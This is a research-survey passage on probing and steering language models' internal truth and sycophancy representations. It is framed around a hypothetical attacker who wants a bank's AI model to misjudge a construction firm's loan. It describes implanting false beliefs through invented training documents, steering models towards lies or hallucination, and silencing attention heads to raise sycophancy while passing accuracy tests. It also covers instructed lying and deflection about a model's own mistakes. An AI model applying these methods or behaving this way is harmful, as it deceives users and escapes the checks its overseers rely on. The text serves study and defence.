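The text before a claim in a document can also influence how a model represents the claim. Schouten and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences about pictures the models could not see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet". They then used probes to estimate whether the models represented the second sentence as true. One of the better probes for Llama 2 7B gave the second sentence an average probability of 0.88 of being true when the first sentence supported it, and 0.11 when the first sentence contradicted it.

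A sensible reader would do the same, but irrelevant premises also had an effect. A sentence about a different picture moved that probe's reading about half as much as a relevant one did. For a similar probe trained on statements without premises, the figure was 96%. Even strings of random letters shifted the readings.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations for a premise in Llama 2 13B along the truth direction, towards "false". The probability that a statement following from the premise was true then fell by up to about 10 percentage points, while statements that the premise contradicted became more probable. An attacker who changes how a model represents one sentence could therefore influence how it represents others that depend on it, although 10 points is a modest effect for someone with full control of the activations.

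Bao and colleagues found less sensitivity to context in Llama 3.1 8B. They put five worked examples before each exam question, and the probes did about equally well whether all five answers were right or three were wrong. The difference may be partly due to their metric, AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A context that shifted every statement's score by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged, but Schouten and colleagues would count the shift as an error.

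In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in the early layers but converged in the middle layers. The middle layers are therefore the best place to start looking for a stable direction, and the problem with negation also disappears there.

### A conversation that reverses the direction

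In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied a model's representations over several exchanges instead of one sentence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. Some were generic questions whose answers no conversation should affect, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

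The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. This let them see how the model represented answers it would not have given itself. They then trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to separate correct from incorrect answers.

A warm-up experiment showed how such a probe can mislead. Researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", a children's game in which people say the reverse of what they mean, and added two examples with wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. The probe's readings also reversed, so wrong answers appeared on the "factual" side. The probe may have found something closer to "the answer that is wanted here" than to factuality. The two usually coincide because developers train models to be correct.

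Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained the probe again with opposite-day questions among its examples. This forced it to find a direction that marks correct answers as correct even while the model is playing the game. To follow this stricter direction through a conversation, they calculated a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here q is a question, a⁺ its correct answer, a⁻ its incorrect answer, and φ the probe's score before σ turns it into a probability. Σ sums over all the questions. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative total means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones on average.

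They replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly.

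| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The "correct" answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the better evidence.

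Who had written the conversation made little difference. The readings reversed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its own replies, partly restored the margin but did not bring it above zero.

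Fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, and a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role a conversation gives it, and that a story labelled as a story does not give it a role.

The construction firm's annual report differs from both cases. It is written as fact, but an uploaded file normally can't add lines to the assistant's side of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not test anything like it.

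They also tried steering the model with a direction, taken from just before it answers, that makes "yes" more likely. With no prior conversation, it did this on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model lean towards "no". On the consciousness questions, steering worked much the same way before and after. So an attacker who chooses a direction using a model with no prior conversation could get the opposite result in a real conversation, and testing it in one long conversation would not show that it works in another.

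The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so size does not seem to protect a model against them. But the researchers tested only a few conversations and could not identify the mechanism behind the reversals. They also read the main direction after the model had its answer, so they don't know whether that direction affects what the model says. The steering experiment doesn't settle this, because it used a different direction.

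### When to call it a belief

It is tempting to say that Gemma came to believe in chakras. Herrmann and Levinstein, who are philosophers, propose four conditions that something inside a model should meet before we call it a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: it should be right about things the model has had every chance to learn.
- Coherence: it should give the same reading when a sentence is reworded, the opposite reading when it is negated, and sensible readings for combinations of sentences.
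- Uniformity: it should work the same way across subjects. A direction that pointed towards "true" for cities and "false" for plants would fail.
- Use: the model should rely on it when it produces text. If someone pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to give worse advice about rain.

Truth directions meet the accuracy condition for simple facts. The evidence for coherence is mixed because of the problems with negation and irrelevant premises, and the counting tests are evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark's results, and those Schouten and colleagues got by moving premises, provide some evidence that models use these directions. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the current probes' readings are not coherent enough to be called the models' "beliefs".

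A probe's accuracy is weak evidence that it has found truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. In a list of such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so the probe might have found any of these properties. Disputed statements would help distinguish the properties, but nobody can label those statements with confidence. The attacker has the same problem with the loan. They can easily label a thousand sentences about cities, but collecting a thousand debts that everyone agrees are manageable is much harder, so they would struggle to check that a direction tracks the judgment they want to corrupt.

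Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must be stable over time. Most people would expect it to be, and a reading that changes sides with the speaker in a scripted argument looks more like role-play than belief.

### Changing what a model says without changing what it represents

Suppose the construction firm's trick works and the assistant writes that the debts are manageable. The model's activations might still represent that statement as false, as if it were playing opposite day, or they might now represent it as true, as with the chakras. The analyst reads the same text either way. But if the bank runs its own copy of the model and monitors it with a probe, the probe could raise an alarm only in the first case.

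Models sometimes give answers even when their activations indicate that those answers are false. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions many times, and 55% of its answers were correct. Among the answers that a probe of its activations rated as probably true, 64% were correct. The activations therefore contained a modest amount of information about correctness that the answers did not reflect.

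In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply they could implant false claims in a model. They tried 24 falsehoods on Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods: describing the falsehood in the model's standing instructions, making small targeted edits to its weights, and training it further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the falsehood as true. They then checked for three signs of belief.

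Researchers looked for three signs that a model believed a false claim it had been trained on. The first was generality. A model that believed cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for more wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The third was a resemblance between the model's activations for the claim and its activations for true statements.

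The targeted edits did poorly throughout. When given instructions, the model convincingly acted as if it believed the false claim, using it even in work several steps removed from the original subject. But it often abandoned the claim when challenged, and its activations still differed from those for real knowledge. Training on invented documents was far more effective. The model maintained most of the false claims through every challenge, and in many cases its activations resembled those for true statements.

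Planting text in a document is more like instructing a model than training it. That may be enough for an attacker, because the analyst is unlikely to argue with her assistant for four rounds. The similarity to instructions also suggests that a probe could help expose planted claims, although the chakra conversation reversed a probe's readings without any training.

Plausible false claims were much easier to train into a model than implausible ones. Models did not consistently treat claims that contradicted basic science as true, even after training. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and used this to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that said so. Invented recent events were much easier to train in. Most of the model's knowledge of an obscure construction firm would come from the annual report, so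 a false statement there about the firm's loans would contradict very little the model had already learned.

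## Can changing a model's activations make it less truthful?

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 invented documents to train a single falsehood into a model. Steering a model's activations takes much less work because it needs no training. Researchers first used steering to make models more truthful, but it also makes them say more false things when applied in the opposite direction. Most experiments show a general rise in errors rather than control over one conclusion.

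### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started by testing LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes trained on the model's activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate at identifying true answers than the model was at producing them.

Their method works on attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from other tokens. They trained a probe on each head's output, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted the output of those heads at every token of the answer:

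a′ = a + ασθ

Here a is the head's output, and θ is a vector of length one that points from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. The outputs have standard deviation σ along θ, and α is again the strength. With α = 2, the output moves two standard deviations towards "true".

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get full marks by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and rose from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, another such version. Vicuna's share of true answers rose even more, from 55.6% to 88.6%. This implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so Vicuna became more truthful partly by giving fewer informative answers.

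The choice of vector also mattered. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's own weights as the direction, and 42.3% with the difference between the averages. So an attacker with an accurate probe does not necessarily have a good steering vector.

These models are now very old, and later attempts have had mixed results. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along directions that separated right from wrong trivia answers. They tried six strengths, and none corrected any wrong answers. They steered at only one position, just before the answer began, which may have been too little. The models also may not have known the answers, in which case steering them towards "true" could not supply them.

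Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, had more success with the larger Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. In their main test, the model's standing instructions described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw, and told it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonest, just as leaving out the note about the broken loan terms would. Steering largely restored honest answers. On a separate honesty benchmark, it raised Llama's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

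### Reversing the sign

A negative α in the formula moves the same outputs towards the average for false answers, as the vector (−4, 2) did in the toy model. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (2024) used one method both to reduce and to increase hallucination (the invention of facts), although it trained a lasting change into the model instead of adding a vector. The version meant to increase hallucination left very few correct answers.

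In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) built a vector for lying from 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth. Adding the vector pushes the model towards lying, and subtracting it pushes the model towards honesty. They count a false answer as a lie only if the model can answer the question correctly and its instructions or goals favour a falsehood, whereas hallucination can occur without such an incentive.

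But adding a direction and subtracting it may not work equally well. A trivia question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so it should be easier to steer a model away from the right answer than toward it. The failure that Roy and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence that trying to make a model less truthful would fail too.

### The Trojan Activation Attack

Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, were among the first to target truthfulness. They attacked four behaviours in Llama 2 and Vicuna: truthfulness, avoidance of toxic language, even-handedness between social groups, and refusal of harmful requests. Their steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers with and without the desired behaviour.

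On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across two 7-billion-parameter models and two question formats. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had similar drops. In one format, the share of true answers from the smallest Llama 2 fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. The same method reduced refusals of toxic prompts by an average of 59 percentage points, so it was much better at removing safety behaviour than at producing falsehoods.

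Wang and Shu also assumed that the attacker wants answers to be less informative as well as less true. That would suit someone who wants to ruin a model, but the construction firm needs the analyst to receive a full page that looks useful.

*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with models, later retested the method on jailbreaking, toxicity and bias, but not on truthfulness. The attack raised Vicuna's rate of biased answers from 65% to almost 100% in one format. It made little difference to the Llama models, whose rates were already about 90% or more. No single attack strength worked across models and tasks. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tried steering along a "dishonesty" direction and found small, inconsistent effects. Many of the steered answers it examined repeated the same few words dozens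 of times.

### Persona vectors for hallucination

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which steer a model towards or away from a character trait. They made vectors for several traits, including sycophancy and hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that making a vector can start from just a plain-language description of the trait.

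Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the recipe, which uses five pairs of standing instructions. For hallucination, one instruction in each pair encourages the model to make things up and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction, which gives 200 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses the recipe and filters the answers at this point. The vector is the usual difference between the two groups' average activations. Researchers compute a vector for each layer and keep the one that steers best.

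Izawa and colleagues applied such vectors to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. As they increased the strength, the answers showed more of the trait and then became incoherent. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths when they pushed towards an extreme trait than when they pushed towards neutral behaviour, so making a model worse while keeping it coherent may be harder than making it better.

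Steering the models at different locations made them hallucinate more while still writing clearly. With coherence kept at 80 or above, steering three attention heads in Qwen gave an average hallucination score of 69. In Llama, the best location gave 56, compared with 26 at the usual one. These figures may understate what is possible, because hallucination itself lowers the coherence score.

Steering the model towards any trait except hallucination lowered its MMLU exam scores by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made its writing incoherent. An organisation that checked its model only with such an exam could therefore miss most kinds of steering. The larger drop for hallucination suggests that this vector also damages answers on unrelated subjects, as one would expect if it pushes the model towards error in general.

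### How strong a push can be

The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5 27B on 313 harmful requests. Only 63 answers passed a coherence test at a strength of 3, and only four did at 5. The requests were not about truthfulness, but the same loss of coherence would expose a false loan assessment.

Researchers handle this by setting a minimum coherence score. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) looks for the strongest expression of a trait that keeps average coherence at or above 75 out of 100. An attacker with a copy of the model could do the same. But an average can hide individual answers that make no sense, and the firm has only one analyst to convince.

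Another approach is to push a token's activation only if it isn't already on the desired side of a boundary. Herbster and colleagues compared two such methods with a constant push. The constant push lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. The selective methods mostly avoided these side effects. They pushed towards honesty, and it remains to be seen whether a selective push towards falsehood would have as few side effects.

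### More errors, or a chosen one

Judgment corruption requires an answer that both serves the attacker's objective and responds appropriately to the user's question. Steering at moderate strengths can probably produce appropriate answers, but making them serve the attacker's objective is much harder, because a vector for "false" or "invented" contains no information about which falsehood the attacker wants.

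Huan and colleagues give an example of this that uses an instruction instead of a vector. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia, without specifying a wrong city, its intermediate layers already favoured names such as Sydney and Melbourne before it began to answer. They also report that lies by omission have a separate direction from outright false statements. This direction is closer to what the construction firm needs, but it still does not determine which fact the model will omit.

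A question with only two answers is an exception. In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a model judges a single statement with "Yes" or "No", and researchers add or remove a truth direction to flip the verdict. If the correct answer to "Can the firm afford the loan?" is no, any error in the verdict helps the firm. But the assistant writes a page, and a model that makes more mistakes may understate the firm's revenue as easily as its debts.

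The best evidence on the difference comes from *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), in which Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues attacked LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a blank answer and fills it in over many passes. On each pass, it makes a new estimate of every token it has not yet finalized. The questions described a situation involving people from two demographic groups and asked, for example, whom to hire, without giving any qualifications. The correct answer was that there was not enough information, but the attacker wanted the model to name one particular group.

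They built a vector from the difference between answers that named the target group and answers that named the other, so it did contain information about the desired conclusion. First they added it at a fixed strength. Then they used feedback to adjust the strength after each pass, adding more of the vector if the desired answer was still unlikely and less as it became more likely. The table shows the results for 400 questions, each asked with the options in three orders.

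| Steering | Named the target group | Named the other group | Not enough information (correct) | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed strength | 34.8% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 2.3% |
| Feedback | 30.4% | 13.8% | 48.1% | 7.8% |

At a fixed strength, the model became much less accurate, but the attacker gained little control. The target group's share of the model's choices rose by 22.0 points and the other group's by 19.3, so only 53% of the additional wrong choices were ones the attacker wanted. With feedback, the shares rose by 17.6 and 2.8 points, so 86% were.

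So activation steering can produce a chosen error, at least in this kind of model. But the model still named the target group less than a third of the time, and about one output in 13 was invalid. It was also choosing between short, labelled options, which is far simpler than assessing a loan. Hashmi and colleagues say feedback works better because each question needs a different steering strength. A constant push is too weak for some questions and strong enough to break the output on others.

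The evidence on truthfulness shows a general loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues changed scores across most categories of question. Wang and Shu counted how many answers became false or uninformative, but did not choose what those answers would say. A bank could detect this kind of damage fairly easily. By the formula for comparing approval rates, asking both the original and the altered model the same 350 or so questions with known answers would usually reveal a fall like the one in Llama 2. A shift in the answers about one firm would not show up in such a test.

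### The access that each experiment assumed

Li, Roy, Huan, Izawa, Herbster and their colleagues all changed activations directly in open models that they ran themselves. Herbster and colleagues point out that this method can't be used on closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service.

The attacker that Wang and Shu describe also starts with open weights, but then releases the altered model or offers it as a web service, hoping that someone will adopt it. As a defence, Wang and Shu suggest checking that a model comes with no additional files. This might not be enough, because Li and colleagues showed that their shift can be written into constants that are part of a model's weights, and published a model altered this way. The same shift with its sign reversed would need no extra file either.

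Hashmi and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised part of the provider's running system. This attacker cannot inspect the weights but can read and change activations, and can see the probability of each answer before the model fixes one. An ordinary language model fixes each token as soon as it is produced, so an attacker could not take repeated readings of these probabilities beforehand.

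They also tried giving each question its own constant strength, equal to the average that feedback had already used on that question. The target group's lead over the other group then grew by 6.7 points instead of 14.9, and 13.4% of outputs were invalid. An attacker who can tune an attack on a copy of the model but cannot adjust it afterwards is in a similar position. The construction firm would be too, once it had sent the bank its annual report.

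## Is sycophancy controlled separately from knowledge?

Steering a model towards falsehood doesn't let an attacker choose the falsehood, but with sycophancy the user supplies the conclusion. If the analyst has already called the construction firm solid, the attacker only needs the assistant to agree with her more readily than it should. In experiments on open models, agreement and factual accuracy often change separately, so an attacker might be able to increase sycophancy and leave the model's knowledge intact. But most of those experiments made models less sycophantic, and there is less evidence for making them more so.

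### Two accounts of a sycophantic answer

Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes two possible explanations. In "blind agreement", the model has learned to please the user and does not distinguish right claims from wrong ones. In "registered-but-overridden", the model's activations mark the claim as wrong, as they would for any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

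The model's answers alone can't show whether it registers the error, because either kind of model might name Canberra when asked neutrally. If the model does register the error, it has an internal signal that a defender could monitor or an attacker could remove.

### Attention heads shared between sycophancy and lying

Pandey looked for that signal in the attention heads of twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. A second set contains true and false statements about other facts, with no user opinion. For each head, Pandey measured how much the average output differed between wrong and right answers in the first set, and between false and true statements in the second. A head with a large difference in both sets may carry a general signal that something is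 wrong.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 208 heads. Pandey listed the 15 with the largest differences in each set. The two lists had 13 heads in common, while two random lists of 15 would share about one (15 × 15 / 208 ≈ 1.1). Across the twelve models, the lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads. Some of this overlap is not specific to these lists, since unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment also shared four to seven times as many heads as expected by chance.

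Pandey then set the output of the 13 heads to zero. Gemma-2-2B's rate of agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Accuracy also changed little in Qwen2.5 32B, going from 68.5% to 67.5%. It stayed at 50% in Qwen3 8B, but guessing would also score 50% if half the statements were true, so this result is only weak evidence that the model's knowledge was unaffected.

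The Gemma result shows that these heads normally help the model reject a user's wrong claim, and that it can judge plain statements without them. The result is weaker evidence that the model detects the error whenever it accepts a wrong claim. Pandey found the heads by comparing wrong claims with right ones, rather than by comparing the wrong claims Gemma accepted with those it rejected. The error signal might therefore have been missing from the 28% of cases in which the unaltered model agreed.

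A separate analysis did compare those cases layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B, the gap between them peaked before the last layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as later layers overriding a correct verdict. A gap that opens early could also mean the model was already leaning towards agreement in the cases where it later agreed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the last layer, so it showed no sign of a late override.

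Silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect in one model, Qwen3 8B. It agreed with every wrong claim before the change, and silencing the heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points, so an attacker who copied the method used on Gemma would have made this model more honest.

### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B start from the same base weights and differ only in their later training. Pandey used them to see what happens inside a model when its developer makes it less sycophantic. The test removed a direction from the activations instead of silencing heads:

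h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here d is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for correct user claims to the average for incorrect ones. The formula subtracts the component of the activation h along d, so later layers can no longer use that direction to tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared with lying | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
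| Rise in agreement after removing the direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Meta's new training cut sycophancy to about a tenth of its earlier rate, but the shared heads hardly changed. Removing one direction brought agreement back to about 30%, undoing roughly three quarters of the reduction. In Gemma-2-27B, the same step raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%. A low sycophancy rate therefore does little to stop someone who can edit activations. However, Pandey's accuracy figures come from silencing heads in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the larger Llama models would keep their factual accuracy when the direction is removed.

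The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is also weaker at this size. When Pandey replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the information it carries about a particular claim, Llama 3.1 70B's sycophancy rose by only 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Llama 3.3's rose by 3 points. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the 57 heads in Llama 3.1 are about 1% of the total and other pathways may do the same work when they are disabled. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the heads contributed little. Copying the heads' activations from right-claim prompts into wrong-claim prompts did shift both models' answers, while copying random heads did not. So the shared heads can influence sycophancy in a large model, but the model may not depend on them.

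### A change that accuracy tests would miss

Enough factual questions would reveal the fall in truthfulness that steering caused in Llama 2, but not the change to Gemma-2-2B, whose factual accuracy did not fall. This helps the attacker because the model passes the buyer's tests, and an analyst who asks a neutral question should get much the same answer as before. The damage appears only when a user has already expressed a mistaken view.

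The bank could easily detect the change by putting wrong opinions into its test questions. By the formula for comparing two rates, about ten questions for each version of the model would usually be enough to reveal a rise from 28% to 81%. But the bank has to think of running that test, and OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy.

Pandey acknowledges that someone with access to the weights could misuse the method. They would also need to get the altered model into use, because an uploaded document, such as an annual report, can't switch off attention heads.

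*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also supports the separation, using steering as a defence. Steering a Gemma 3 model towards truth made its answers more accurate both before and after a user challenged them, but hardly changed how often the challenge made it drop a right answer. Steering it away from sycophancy greatly reduced such reversals and left accuracy almost unchanged. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both directions, much less than Pandey's typical two thirds. Pandey attributes the difference to prompt formats. If so, an attacker could not rely on heads identified with one kind of prompt to work with another.

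### How a user's opinion gets into the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026; not the group that introduced persona vectors) reports a mechanism that fits neither account neatly. The researchers chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user stated a wrong answer. They then copied activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answer.

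In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to help at around layer 12, but the model's choice of answer became readable only from layer 17. So the user's opinion entered the computation before the model retrieved an answer, and influenced which one it retrieved. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from those heads much better than the correct one. Switching off a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy, with little effect on accuracy on prompts without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

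On this evidence, the model knows the answer in the sense that it would give it if asked neutrally. After the user states an opinion, the model may never retrieve that answer, so there would be nothing to override. Chen and colleagues also suspect that Pandey's heads represent truthfulness more than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting right and wrong opinions.

The most influential early heads are mostly different when the user expresses doubt without proposing another answer. For three other ways of stating an opinion, including a description that shared no words with the answer, eight of the top ten heads were the same as before. For "Are you sure?", only four were. Several of the new heads encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. That is much closer to the account in which the model represents the truth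 and then overrides it. Each account may be partly right, but for different kinds of pressure.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether sycophancy has much to do with pleasing the user. A model should revise its answer when it receives good new information. They argue that in factual sycophancy, the same process gives too much weight to the user's unsupported word, which is weak evidence.

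One study tested four recent commercial models on exam questions, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer and varying who made it. The models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. It should have changed their behavior if they were merely trying to please the user.

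Models that were more easily swayed by users were also more easily swayed by sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Sonnet 5's higher rate is not all sycophancy, and Opus 5 was harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. When a more credible source made the suggestions, the rates rose to 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

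Shapira and colleagues then used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, in each of two small open models, and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often, and their scores for reading, factual recall and coding stayed close to the original. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, including correct ones. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Sycophancy therefore seems fairly separate from stored knowledge, but much less separate from the ability to learn from a document.

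This is promising for the construction firm. A false statement attributed to an auditor may influence the assistant more than the analyst's good opinion of the firm would, and it doesn't require her to think well of the firm.

### Agreement, praise and opinion

An attacker may want a model to agree more without flattering more, since users quickly noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and flattery can be separated. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's wrong claim, genuine agreement as repeating a right one, and sycophantic praise as complimenting the user extravagantly, whatever the claim. They used only simple sums and factual questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked neutrally.

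They made a steering vector for each behaviour in the usual way. In Qwen3 30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By layer 25 the cosine was 0.07. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, and the middle layers seem to represent whether that agreement is warranted. The vector for praise was nearly at right angles to both in every layer.

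Steering affected one behaviour at a time. Averaged over layers, it changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points in Qwen3 30B, 10.4 points in Qwen3 4B and 7.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest side effect on either of the other behaviours averaged 1.5 points or less. A model steered in this way would still agree with users who were right, and it would not start praising them excessively. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that such techniques could make models more manipulatively agreeable.

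The effects were much smaller on realistic questions. When users mentioned popular misconceptions, such as a secret military base under Denver's airport, unaltered Qwen3 30B agreed with the misinformation 49.8% of the time. Strong steering raised this to only 52.7%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 45.3%. An attacker would gain little from three extra points, although the unaltered model already agrees often enough to be useful to one.

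The loan assessment mixes fact and opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines sycophancy about both. In its factual conversations, a model corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user objects. In its opinion conversations, the model starts out neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view.

One probe was trained on factual sycophancy and another on opinion sycophancy, and each was then tested on the other type. In Gemma 3 12B, the factual probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, and the opinion probe had 0.87 on facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, these scores were only 0.61 and 0.70, although each probe scored above 0.9 on its own type. The steering vectors for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the opinion vector could change opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points,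 but the factual vector could change it by only 19.

So an attacker who wanted Llama to endorse the analyst's judgment as well as her factual claims might need two vectors, while one might be enough for Gemma. Some of the difference could come from the data. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and wording, but they expect some subtle differences unrelated to sycophancy to remain.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, provide a further hint that "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. They generated answers at seven levels of sycophancy and searched Llama 3.1 8B's activations for components that grew steadily with the level. The components they found included ones for honorific greetings, submissive role-play and grandiose claims of authority. A vector built from such examples could change a model's tone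 as well as how readily it agrees.

### Control without the natural mechanism

Vectors that weren't made to control sycophancy can still influence it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared ready-made vectors for general roles, including Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, with a vector built from about 2,000 labelled examples of sycophancy. They tested them on philosophical questions on which the user had stated a view. Although the vectors for these three roles were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one, on average they had 68% of its effect on the model's preference for the user's answer in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen3 32B.

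Qwen steered as a Skeptic or a Judge also answered all 16 factual test claims correctly. This again fits the idea that deference and knowledge are separate, but 16 easy claims would reveal only severe damage to the model's knowledge. Random vectors of the same size also lowered Qwen's sycophancy, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

These results are more useful to a defender than to an attacker, who can't rely on an agreeable-sounding role from a public library to make a model more agreeable. Kelkar and colleagues also tried conformist roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator, but these did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. The effects in Gemma were tiny. Qwen already sided with the user 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase, and steering it strongly towards Pacifist made it repeat the same phrase.

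*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested how much of ordinary sycophancy passes through a direction that can control it. Steering Qwen2.5 7B along this direction lowered its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. The paper then compared runs where the model was instructed to give sycophantic answers with runs where it was instructed to do the opposite. Swapping only the activation's component along the direction between these runs removed 30% of the difference in the model's preferences, while swapping the whole activation at that layer removed 81%.

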